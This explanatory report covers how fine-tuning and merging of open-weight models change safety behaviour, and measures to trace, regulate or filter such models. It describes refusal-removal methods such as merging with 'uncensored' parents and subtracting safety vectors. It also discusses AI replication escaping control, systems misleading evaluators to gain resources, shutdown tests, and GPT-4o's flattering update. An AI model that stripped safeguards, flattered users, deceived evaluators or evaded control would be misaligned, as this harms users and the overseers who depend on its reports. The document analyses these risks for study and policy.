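In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. They gave each merged model a fixed set of prompts and used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to judge the answers. Their remedy was to include artificial safety examples in the data used to choose how to merge the models.

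Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested how much the result depends on the parents. They took three base models that developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and merged each one separately with a math fine-tune and with an "uncensored" version of itself. Using four merging methods and five values of λ, they made 120 merged models. They gave each model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed that it was.

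| Base model | Harmful answers before merging | After merging in the math parent | After merging in the uncensored parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | Between 51% and 65% | Between 51% and 65% |

For Qwen and Llama, the title of the 2024 paper holds, because only the uncensored parent made the merged model worse. The apparent improvement with the math parent is mostly an artifact of how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text. For Mistral, which refused less to begin with, even the math parent made the merged model worse. Results from the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points, so an outsider cannot avoid the problem by switching between them.

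These rates are for requests made once, in plain words. Ma and colleagues found that models with similar rates could differ greatly when someone tried hard to get around their refusals, so a low rate in the table does not prove that a merge is safe.

A merge can also keep one safety behavior and lose another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Google's small Gemma-3-1B. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale and got 77.0% right. The other learned to refuse disguised harmful requests and refused 88.0% of them. Equal-weight merges of the two still refused 81% to 85%, but they graded at most 12.9% of requests correctly, which is worse than guessing. They also refused more harmless requests than the original Gemma.

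Choudhary and colleagues attribute the difference to size. The refusing copy had trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with about 9,000 for the grading copy, and its weights had changed four to five times as much. The two sets of changes hardly conflicted in direction. When they retrained the refusing copy on only 9,000 examples, three of the four merging methods still lost the grading skill. The fourth kept more of it, 20.0%, but its refusals fell to 29.2%. Size therefore explains only part of the difference. Grading may be too delicate a skill to survive when merging halves the weight changes behind it.

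People also merge a model with its own raw base, usually to recover abilities that later training weakened. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the base's share rose, scores on a test of toxic language fell toward the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed flat. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base, which anyone can already download. The measurements fit that claim for these two models, but merging does not guarantee it, because a merged model's behavior need not lie between its parents' behaviors. For example, averaging the weights of two models that both compute 6x can produce a model that outputs 0, and the Japanese math merge scored far above all three of its parents.

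### Merges that restore safety

The same arithmetic can restore a model's refusals. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) takes a fine-tuned model that has lost its refusals and adds a safety vector, the difference between a safe model's weights and those of a copy that complies with harmful requests. It reports that refusals return with little or no loss of performance. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting such a vector has the opposite effect, so someone who wants a model that refuses nothing can use the same method.

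Ma and colleagues repaired merges by removing part of a parent's changes before adding them. They compared each base with a version altered to refuse less, found the directions in which the weights differed, and deleted whatever part of the new parent's changes lay along those directions. If s is a single such direction with length 1 and τ is the parent's change, the repaired change is

τ′ = τ − (s · τ)s

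In the Qwen merge with the uncensored parent, deleting the directions cut harmful answers from 46% to 18%, slightly below the original model's 20%. Harmful answers fell from 31% to 18% for Llama and from 59% to 48% for Mistral, close to the original models' rates. Math scores barely changed, because about 99% of the uncensored parent's change lay along the deleted directions, compared with 0.1% of the math parent's.

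The 99% result is partly due to the test's design, since Ma and colleagues found the directions using models altered by the same method. When they merged in a Qwen model that someone had made compliant by further training, its changes lay in other directions and the repair had almost no effect (47% before, 45% after). The repair therefore counters one known way of removing refusals, and only when the person merging the models chooses to apply it.

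*AlignMerge* (2025) limits how far the merged model may move from a parent model chosen for its safety. In its examples, plain merging produced borderline answers that scored just below a toxicity classifier's threshold. The limited merge stayed close to the safe parent without copying its worst behaviors, such as refusing to discuss any protest.

### Merging as sexual reproduction

Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, a summary of the M2N2 research, describes merging as mating and compares the movable cut to swapping stretches of DNA instead of whole chromosomes. The comparison is useful because a merge has two or more parents, can combine changes that arose in separate lines, and needs no help from the original developer. Neither Mistral nor the makers of the three parent models took part in the merge that produced the Japanese math model. In worker honeybees,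 by contrast, the genes of two laying workers can come together only after a queen mates with one of their sons.

The need for a common base also resembles a species boundary. Abrantes and colleagues suggest defining a species as a group of models that can merge with one another but not with outsiders. They expect, but have not tested, that models that evolve together will be under pressure to stay compatible, because a line that drifts too far can no longer produce working offspring.

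The comparison fails for inheritance, because a parent passes on a gene whole or not at all, whereas averaging blends the parents' weights. If the German parent's child merges with a model that lacks the German changes, and so does the grandchild, the change of 0.4 to weight 1 shrinks to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. With genes, on average one great-grandchild in eight would carry the trait at full strength. Repeated averaging should therefore weaken a dangerous alteration, but it would weaken refusals too. Adding differences in full avoids the dilution and, unlike animal reproduction, can let a child inherit everything that both parents learned.

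The species boundary is also weaker for models. Distillation carries behavior between unrelated models, and stacking layers can occasionally work where averaging cannot. Merging can also produce 1,000 trial models from which someone keeps the best, unlike reproduction in bees. In that respect it is closer to breeding, because a program chooses which models to merge but people write the test that decides which results to keep.

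Merges are still a small share of downloads, and outsiders can combine only some models, even within the Qwen family. Someone who has fine-tuned the version with 8 billion weights can average the result only with other descendants of that version.

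## Measures against outside reproduction and how well they work

Honeybee workers can police one another because every egg in the colony is within reach and the queen's eggs carry chemicals that workers' eggs usually lack. Developers, websites and governments have a harder job with modified AI models because they have to find each model, work out which rule it breaks and have some power over the person who made it.

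| Measure | Who enforces it | How a breach comes to light | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | The developer, in court | Someone recognizes the parent model | Private and anonymous derivatives |
| Gating and removal | The hosting site | Users' reports and the site's own checks | Copies on other sites |
| Screening of training data | The fine-tuning service | Automatic checks of the customer's examples | Harm from data that look harmless |
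| EU rule on modifiers | The European Commission | The modifier's own paperwork, or an investigation | Nearly all fine-tuning |
| Filtering the base model's training data | Nobody, once training is over | There is no rule to break | Behavior that doesn't depend on the missing knowledge |

### Licences and hosting sites

A licence restrains only people whom the developer can identify and sue. Moonshot's terms require large products to credit Kimi K2.5, but the public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Kimi only because Cursor's servers exposed an internal name. About 15% of derivative models on Hugging Face carry a different licence label from their parent model. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a program computes them. If it doesn't, a licence may bind only people who agreed to it, which may not include those who got the weights from a third party.

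European law gives developers a reason to keep their licences permissive. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its rules for AI models, developers of open models can skip some of the required documentation if their licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model. A developer that forbade modification would lose this exemption. The exemption does not cover the most advanced models.

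Hosting sites can act faster than courts. Hugging Face lets publishers gate a model, so that users must log in and accept terms, or wait for approval, before they can download it. Gating is weak protection because one approved user can spread the file, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

Hosting sites also block or remove models. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from the notorious forum 4chan. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models made to imitate real people. In July of that year, the news site 404 Media reported that users had since moved more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face.

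Removal also depends on what a site forbids. If a site's rules allow models altered to refuse less, uploading one is not a violation that the site could detect. The "uncensored" version of Qwen3.6-35B was still on Hugging Face in August 2026.

### Screening by fine-tuning services

The provider of a fine-tuning service has more control over its customers than a developer has through a licence, because the provider receives the training data and usually keeps the weights. When OpenAI opened its service in 2023, it said it would check customers' examples with its moderation tools and GPT-4. Such checks can stop a customer who uploads openly harmful examples.

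Checks on fine-tuning data do much less about harm that arises from ordinary data. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on general instructions through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The checks would probably also miss a preference hidden in number sequences, as in the subliminal learning experiments.

The provider can instead test the finished model, which also catches misbehavior the customer didn't intend. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the usual test questions can miss misbehavior that appears only in conversations resembling the training data. A careful provider would therefore write new test questions for each customer's data, which is expensive when customers have trained hundreds of thousands of models.

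Screening also affects only the provider's own lineage, and a customer whom OpenAI turns away can still fine-tune gpt-oss-20b.

### The European rule on modifiers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when the Commission thinks these duties apply. The main indicator is the amount of computing used in training. A model usually counts as general-purpose if this exceeds 10²³ arithmetic operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

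An outsider who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For gpt-oss-20b, a third is about 70,000 hours on one H100 chip, or $140,000 at $2 an hour. Beeching and colleagues' 18-minute run would have to be more than 230,000 times longer to reach that threshold. Cursor exceeded it, by a factor of nine if its training of Composer 2 used three times as much computing as Moonshot's training of the original model.

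Outsiders often don't know how much computing the developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission uses a fixed figure in such cases. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this figure as a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for those "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need more than 9,000 hours to reach the lower figure.

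Above the threshold, anyone who modifies an ordinary model has to document only the changes and the new training data. Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for that class, including testing the model, reporting serious incidents and notifying the Commission.

The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, the Commission counts any further training by the developer as part of the same model's life, however much computing it takes. If OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b for another 100,000 hours, the Commission would still treat the result as the same model, whereas the same training by an outsider would produce a new one.

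The amount of computing used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to how much the modifier adds to its abilities, but a poor one to how much its conduct changes. A fine-tuning run far below the threshold can remove most of a model's refusals. Slaughter and May describe computing as only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could in principle pursue a modification that used little computing on that ground, but its FAQ suggests that it won't. The FAQ says outsiders become providers only in exceptional circumstances and presents the high threshold as support for innovation.

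As of October 2026 the one-third rule appears to stand. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission says it will enforce the Act on this reading. It has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's document is dated July 18, 2025 and gives the same 10²³ figure, so the later date looks like a mistake rather than a new version. Mayer Brown's account of the amendments that took effect in July 2026 mentions no change to the duties of modifiers.

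The rule has been enforceable for only two months, so it is too early to tell whether it works. It is most likely to work against companies like Cursor, which have customers in Europe and a reputation to protect. It places no requirements on most fine-tuners, so nobody has to document the changes they make.

Under one of the 2026 amendments, the EU bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems sold without reasonable safeguards against such use, from December 2, 2026. The ban applies regardless of how much computing was used, so it could cover a system built on a 16 MB adapter. Breaches are also easier to notice, because the images have victims who can complain.

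### Tracing a model to its parent

Enforcing a licence requires proof that one model descends from another. The records on Hugging Face are of limited help because uploaders name the parent model themselves and nobody checks. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of descent in the models themselves.

Some existing methods compare the outputs of two models. They can show that the models are related but not which came first, because similarity is symmetric. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also infers which came first. The method relies on the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples, and that the model's descendants inherit this increase.

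For each task τ on which someone may have trained a model, the investigator collects a set of questions with correct answers. Let S_m(x, y) be the average log-probability per token that model m gives to answer y after question x. The deviation of model m from model f on that task is the average difference over the examples:

δ_τ(f → m) = average of [S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y)]

If f is the parent of m, the deviation should be large and positive for one task and close to zero for the others. If f is the grandparent, it should be large and positive for two tasks. If f is the child, it should be negative for the task f learned.

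Suppose someone trains gpt-oss-20b on legal drafting, and someone else then trains the legal model on German. The final model gives higher probabilities to the right answers in both law and German than gpt-oss-20b does. Compared with the legal model, it improves only in German, so the legal model is the likelier parent. Ogawa and colleagues turn these differences into a score for every ordered pair of models, and a program finds the family tree with the highest total score.

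Researchers tested a method for identifying a model's parent on 25 family trees of seven or nine models each, which they had grown from three base models and seven tasks. When they used the actual training examples as questions, the method identified the right parent for 74% of the models, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven. With fresh examples of the same kind, which an investigator is more likely to have, it still did better on average than a method based on output similarity.

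An accuracy of 74% is good for a method that does not use the weights, but too low to support a lawsuit on its own. If its errors were independent, the method would get three successive links right only about 41% of the time.

Ogawa and colleagues also tested the method on an easier problem than the real one. They kept the training settings the same throughout each tree and left out merges. The method needs log-probabilities, which many commercial services don't return. It also assumes that the investigator knows every task used to train the models and that no model in the tree is missing, but people keep many fine-tunes on Hugging Face private and describe others poorly. The method is better suited to narrower questions, such as whether a contractor really fine-tuned the base model that a customer paid for.

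Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, deal with a dispute over a single pair of models. They imagine a trusted authority that receives the weights of both, the suspected child's perhaps through a court. The owner of the parent also supplies a set of test inputs and θ₀, the weights from which the parent's training started. The authority then calculates the weights of a third model from those of the parent (θ_P) and the child (θ_C):

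θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

This third model represents what the child lost or changed in fine-tuning. If the child is an exact copy of the parent, the third model is just the parent's untrained starting point, because nothing has changed. The authority runs all three models on the test inputs and turns their responses into lists of numbers. If the child descends from the parent, adding the child's list to the third model's should give roughly the parent's list. The authority accepts the claim if the match exceeds a set threshold.

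Shang and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, image generators and language models. They considered a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model, perhaps over several generations, to hide its origin, and someone who falsely presents a close relative of a model as its parent. They report that the method verified descent reliably in both situations and for all three kinds of model. Their theorem shows only that a true child must pass the test. An unrelated model might pass too, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. The evidence that unrelated models fail comes from their experiments.

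The method also assumes that the authority will keep the owner's evidence safe, but no such authority yet oversees public models. Anyone can get the weights of a published derivative, but in a case like Cursor's, a court would have to order the company to hand over its weights.

A worker bee that identifies another worker's egg knows enough to eat it, but even with perfect tracing, identifying a derivative of gpt-oss-20b would not be enough reason to act against it, since most derivatives are legal and many are useful. Tracing is more helpful for finding relatives of a faulty model. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuned models tend to inherit their parent's weaknesses, so a developer with a reliable family tree would know which models' users to warn.

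### Safety that survives modification

A developer that can't monitor the models others derive from its own can try to limit what those models can be trained to do. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested this by removing text about biological threats from the data before training. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on the filtered data and others on all of it. The models trained on filtered data scored much lower on knowledge of biological threats and about as well as the others on unrelated tests.

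The researchers then trained the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what earlier protections added after training withstood. By contrast, training on 100 ordinary examples can remove the protection that refusals provide.

The difference is probably that a model trained to refuse still has the relevant knowledge, so a little more training can undo the refusals. A model trained on filtered data lacks that knowledge, so an outsider has to teach it.

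Filtering also needs no enforcement after release, and every fine-tune, adapter and quantization starts without the filtered knowledge. Merging two derivatives of a filtered base model shouldn't add that knowledge unless an outsider has taught it to one of them.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so filtering protects less when a model is connected to a search engine. It covers only subjects that a developer can define and remove. Developers cannot filter out dishonesty this way, because a model needs to understand lying to follow a novel or notice fraud. Filtering also does nothing about models that are already public. The experiment stopped at 300 million tokens, a small amount for a well-funded group, and used a model a third the size of gpt-oss-20b.

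Methods that alter a finished model to make later harmful training fail have a weaker record. Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two of them in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the test conditions could make the protection look much weaker than its inventors had reported.

Developers can also test how dangerous outsiders could make a model while it is still possible to withhold the weights. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the company filtered some dangerous data from the models' training. Before release, it then trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The copy did not reach the level that OpenAI classifies as high risk, but this result may become outdated as outsiders gain better methods and data.

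### Proposals to control replication itself

Most of the measures so far deal with what people do to models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want rules for the conditions that let AI systems evolve. The abstract of their paper, reproduced by The Living Library, proposes gating replication, treating model variants as genetic material and reshaping selection to disfavor deception and loss of control. Gating replication means that a system can be copied only with permission. The announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes further and calls for centralized human control over reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

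Nobody can control the reproduction of open weights that people have already downloaded. Applied strictly, the proposal would stop developers from publishing capable models but leave existing ones in circulation. It is easier to apply to systems that can copy themselves, which are few and mostly in laboratories. Even Boudry supports a ban on releasing those systems.

Rana and Singh agree with the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios but say regulators can't act on it until someone turns it into tests. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing reviews of AI systems, based on the five properties that would let a system become a lineage. Developers of high-impact agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) would have to record the descent of each agent's adapters and merges as well as its prompts, memory and tools.

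Release would then depend on fixed requirements. An agent could not obtain cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision. It would run in an isolated environment, with independent logs of its riskier actions. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its maker could revoke, and the agent would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

These conditions are more specific than the call for complete control, and an auditor could check several of them with a yes or no. Rana and Singh call them thresholds but give no numbers, such as how often an agent may fail a shutdown test. Their rules also apply only to developers of high-impact systems, so they wouldn't cover an outsider with a single chip. Revocation works on a company's servers because the company can refuse to run a variant whose signature it has cancelled. On a home computer, it would work only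 if the user chose software that enforces the cancellation.

### Whether imperfect control selects for escape

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that control over AI reproduction must be complete, because any imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever helps a variant escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If this general argument about evolution holds for today's models, licences, removals and screening could make matters worse by leaving behind the derivatives that are hardest to catch.

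The argument requires that variants differ in how easily someone can catch them and that they pass this difference on. It does not require them to copy themselves. Suppose a hosting site removes a share a of the forbidden models that are easy to detect and a smaller share b of those that are hard to detect. If p is the share of hard-to-detect models before a round of removals and p′ the share afterwards, then

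p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − b)/(1 − a)

Suppose there are 1,000 forbidden models, ten of them hard to detect, and each round removes 90% of the easy-to-detect models (a) and 50% of the hard-to-detect ones (b). After three rounds, the hard-to-detect share has risen from 1% to 56%, which is the effect Müller and colleagues fear, but the total has fallen to about two.

Bacteria recover from such a loss by dividing, but models recover only if people copy the survivors or make new ones, so the danger depends on demand. The move from Civitai to Hugging Face shows that demand can be strong enough. In that case, however, the models survived because their users found another site, not because the models had changed. What those users learned about evading a ban is not stored in the weights, so the next model does not inherit it.

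When people do the copying, evasion may come sooner than it does with bacteria, because people can plan it and bacteria have to wait for a useful mutation. But a government can deter people, who fear fines and lost accounts.

Imperfect control can still deter, as policing does among honeybees. It deters fine-tuners less, since a failed 18-minute run costs them only about 60 cents in rented computing. If a site removed 99% of forbidden uploads, an attempt would still be worthwhile for anyone who valued a surviving model at more than $60, leaving aside the work of preparing the data. Penalties for the uploader would therefore deter more than better detection would.

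The argument is stronger where people choose models by testing how they behave, because the trait that gets a model chosen is then in its weights. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing each system gets. That allocation is the system's fitness, so people control reproduction completely in Harris's model, as they do in the breeder scenario.

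Harris finds that this is not enough to make fitness rise over time, since a line of systems could keep designing worse successors. He then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Under these assumptions, the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach. Open-weight models probably meet the second assumption easily, since exact copying is the normal way to share them.

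The result is reassuring only if fitness measures what people want. If a system gains computing resources partly through real ability and partly by misleading its evaluators, selection favors both. A system that deserves 70 points and gets 70 loses to one that deserves 65 but misleads its evaluators into giving it 75. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. That works for code that either runs or doesn't, but it is much harder for honesty or restraint, the traits people would most like to protect.

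In his model, AI systems don't communicate with each other or adjust to what people do. The model also concerns the long run and assumes that AI systems write their own successors, whereas people choose the training data for nearly all of today's derivatives. But the part about misleading evaluators requires only that people repeatedly select models by judgment, as developers and downloaders already do.

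Boudry accepts that systems reproducing on their own would be very hard to eradicate, for the reason Müller and colleagues give. He expects an arms race rather than a disaster, because computer viruses and the defenses against them have improved together for decades, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites can do great damage without wiping out their hosts, as the Cape honeybee clone does by destroying thousands of colonies a year.

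If models could copy themselves, the survivors of a purge would no longer depend on human demand to recover, which would remove the main weakness in the argument for complete control. Even if defenders deleted 99% of the copies in every round, the population would still grow whenever each survivor made more than 100 new copies. Making 100 copies of a file is easy, but finding enough computers to run them would be the practical limit.

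## Calculating what outside descendants do to population-level alignment

A fine-tuned model that has lost its refusals does little harm if nobody uses it. Measuring how outsiders affect AI as a whole therefore requires combining how each model behaves with how much people use it, and tracking both as descendants replace older models.

### An average weighted by use

Let qᵢ be the share of all AI use that goes to model i, and zᵢ the share of its answers that keep to intended behavior. Population-level alignment is

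z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ

If one model handles 95% of use and behaves as intended 98% of the time, and another handles the remaining 5% and behaves as intended 80% of the time, the average across all use is 97.1%.

Use and intended behavior both need definitions before anyone can measure them. Use can mean people, conversations or tokens, and the choice affects the result, because a coding agent working overnight can process as many tokens as thousands of short conversations. Intended behavior is harder to define. If each maker's own intentions set the standard, a criminal's scam-writing model scores close to 100%, since it does what he wants. If the original developer's intentions set it, an outsider who teaches a model to discuss dissidents lowers the score whenever the developer had trained it to avoid the subject. The calculation needs one standard for every model, so the examples below assume a short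 list of behaviors that most people would accept, such as telling the truth and refusing to help with weapons.

Average alignment across a population of models can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a popular derivative handles 5% of all conversations and gives a bad answer in 20% of them, and each bad answer does one unit of harm. A second derivative handles one conversation in a million and always gives a bad answer, but its answers help people make weapons, so each does a million units of harm. The popular model lowers the average by up to one percentage point and the rare one by at most 0.0001 points, but the rare one does 100 times as much harm.

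Harris reaches a related result in his model of AI systems that design their successors. If there is a limit to how bad a system can be for people, and usefulness to people tends to rise with success in getting computing resources, then average usefulness settles at the level expected of the most successful systems. Without such a limit, a catastrophe remains possible even when the population is as successful as it can be. Population-level alignment has the same weakness, so it should be accompanied by a separate count of rare, severe failures.

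### Selection and transmission

The average can change in two ways. People can switch between models that behave differently, or the models' descendants can behave differently from their parents. Biologists separate these effects with an equation that George Price devised for evolving populations:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here w is the factor by which use of a model and its descendants grows, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the difference between the descendants' alignment and their parent's. If people still use the parent, it counts as one of its own descendants, with no change in alignment. All averages, including the covariance (Cov) and the expected value (E), weight each model by its share of use. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, allows such weights, for example to count larger animals more heavily.

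The covariance term measures selection. It is positive if better-behaved models gain use faster than others, and negative if worse-behaved models do. Gardner notes that it equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of growth against the trait. Selection therefore has no effect if every model behaves equally well, however quickly people switch between them.

The other part, transmission, covers changes between parent and child. It is zero when people only copy models exactly, and negative when fine-tuning weakens good behavior. In Harris's model, people control selection but not transmission, because the systems write their own successors. With open weights, outsiders choose the training data, so people also control transmission, though the original developer does not.

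The equation assigns each offspring to a single parent, so merged models need an adjustment. Gardner handles sexual reproduction by counting sperm and eggs, each of which comes from one parent. For a merge of two models, one could similarly credit half of its use to each parent.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of any population and predicts nothing by itself. Some critics call it vacuous, like a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. To apply the equation to AI, researchers would have to measure each model's share of use, how fast that use grows, and how much alignment changes from parent to child.

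### A case with two lineages

Suppose two lineages start with equal use. Models behave as intended 98% of the time in the first and 90% in the second, for an average of 94%. The first lineage's models and use then stay the same. Use of the second grows by half, and its descendants, which outsiders have altered, behave as intended 80% of the time.

The average growth factor w̄ is (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25. The covariance is the average of wz minus the product of the two averages:

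Cov(w, z) = (0.98 + 1.5 × 0.90)/2 − 1.25 × 0.94 = 1.165 − 1.175 = −0.010

Selection therefore contributes −0.010/1.25 = −0.008, or a loss of 0.8 percentage points. Only the altered lineage contributes to transmission:

E(wΔz)/w̄ = (0.5 × 1.5 × −0.10)/1.25 = −0.060

The average falls by 0.8 + 6.0 = 6.8 points, from 94% to 87.2%. The altered lineage now has 60% of use and behaves as intended 80% of the time, while the other has 40% of use and does so 98% of the time. Calculating the average directly from these figures gives the same result: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 98% = 87.2%.

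Most of the damage comes from the changes outsiders made, and only a small part from users moving toward the worse lineage. If the altered lineage's use had not grown, the average would still have fallen by 5 points. If its use had grown but its descendants had behaved like their parents, the average would have fallen by only 0.8. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies the same equation to human traditions and suggests that the changes people make in passing on a tradition may explain its useful features better than selection among traditions does. The two-lineage case is invented, so it doesn't show that AI follows the same pattern, but it does show that measuring the popularity of bad models can miss most of the damage.

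### When outsiders barely matter

The result depends heavily on how much use the altered lineage has at the start. The table changes only that input.

| Altered lineage's starting share of use | Average before | Average after | Lost through selection | Lost through transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.0% | 87.2% | 0.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 20% | 96.4% | 93.1% | 0.6 points | 2.7 points |
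| 5% | 97.6% | 96.7% | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 1% | 97.9% | 97.7% | 0.04 points | 0.15 points |

If the outsiders' descendants start as 1% of the population, they can lose 10 points of alignment and grow much faster than other models, and the population's average alignment will still change by no more than 0.2 points.

The real share is probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Open models account for about 20% of AI use, measured in tokens, and modified models make up about 41% of downloads of the most popular models on Hugging Face. Multiplying the two gives about 8%. This is only a rough guide because it counts the original developers' own variants and leaves out models trained through fine-tuning services.

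If the starting share were 8% and the other inputs stayed the same, the average would fall by about 1.4 points. The assumed loss of 10 points per descendant may also be too large. Han and Takahashi tested seven published Llama derivatives, which lost a median of 2 points on harmful requests. With that loss, the average would fall by about 0.5 points.

These estimates could quickly become outdated because a single product can move a large amount of use to an outsider's model, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Users can switch lineages this way without knowing it.

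The transmission term also changes which base model is best for the population. A developer might have to choose between a model that scores 98% but loses 10 points whenever someone fine-tunes it and one that scores 95% but loses only 2. The first model scores higher at release, but its fine-tuned descendants score 88%, while the second model's score 93%. Harris describes a similar effect in biology called "survival of the flattest", in which a very successful type can lose out to a less successful one if most mutations ruin its offspring but leave the other type's offspring viable. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

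### The added risk of an open release

A fall in average alignment doesn't show how much harm a release caused, because users of a bad model might have used an equally bad one otherwise. Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk, which is the risk to society that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If 950 of 1,000 scammers already use an older open model that writes convincing messages, a new model with the same skill can raise the number using such a model by at most 50, even if all 950 switch to it.

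Few people have measured how much risk open releases add. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with the tools people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that open models have clear benefits but that it is uncertain how much risk they add compared with closed ones. It is plausible that open releases add little risk for many models, but that claim is mostly untested, as is the claim that they add a lot.

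Marginal risk can also mislead when developers apply it to one release at a time. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one. If each of 20 successive releases raises the risk by 3% over the one before, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but the total risk rises by about 81%. Comparing each release with the tools available on a fixed earlier date would show the trend, though it would also count the risk from earlier releases against each developer.

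Outsiders keep changing the model after the comparison, which is also a difficulty. The framework gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around its refusals. Later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further. The framework recommends agreeing in advance on which events require a new evaluation of what has changed. For open models that exceed the best closed ones, it also proposes the strictest testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring.

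Few open models would qualify for that strictest level if they continue to trail closed models by several months. But an open model that is slightly less capable may be far more useful to a criminal, because the company behind a closed model can strengthen its refusals and ban accounts. Open models should therefore be compared with what a criminal can get the closed model to do, rather than with its full capability.

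### The case for a single responsible developer

A developer that keeps its weights private is the obvious party to blame when its model causes harm. It can also withdraw the model or correct it for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. If OpenAI had published those weights, people could have kept using and fine-tuning the flattering version.

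The effect of losing control over derivatives can be measured in points of average alignment, weighted by use. Suppose a flaw lowers every model's score by 10 points, and half of all use is on the developer's servers and half on derivatives that outsiders run. When the developer fixes its own model, the average recovers 5 points. If the makers of derivatives with a fifth of outside use then rebuild them from the corrected base, it recovers another point. The average stays 4 points lower until the other makers act, and some may have abandoned their models.

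This argument depends on the developer noticing the flaw and wanting to fix it. GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, treat the episode as a sign that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse. The developer may have little reason to correct a flaw that users like, and may never learn of one that appears only in rare conversations.

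Outsiders can help find such flaws when they have the weights. Much of the evidence on fine-tuning and merging comes from researchers who altered open models without the developer's involvement. They could not have merged two closed models. OpenAI's researchers examined GPT-4o's internals, but nobody outside the company can repeat that work without its permission.

### Errors that models share

Central control also means that any flaw the developer misses reaches everyone who uses its model. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can be the best choice for each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgments would, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

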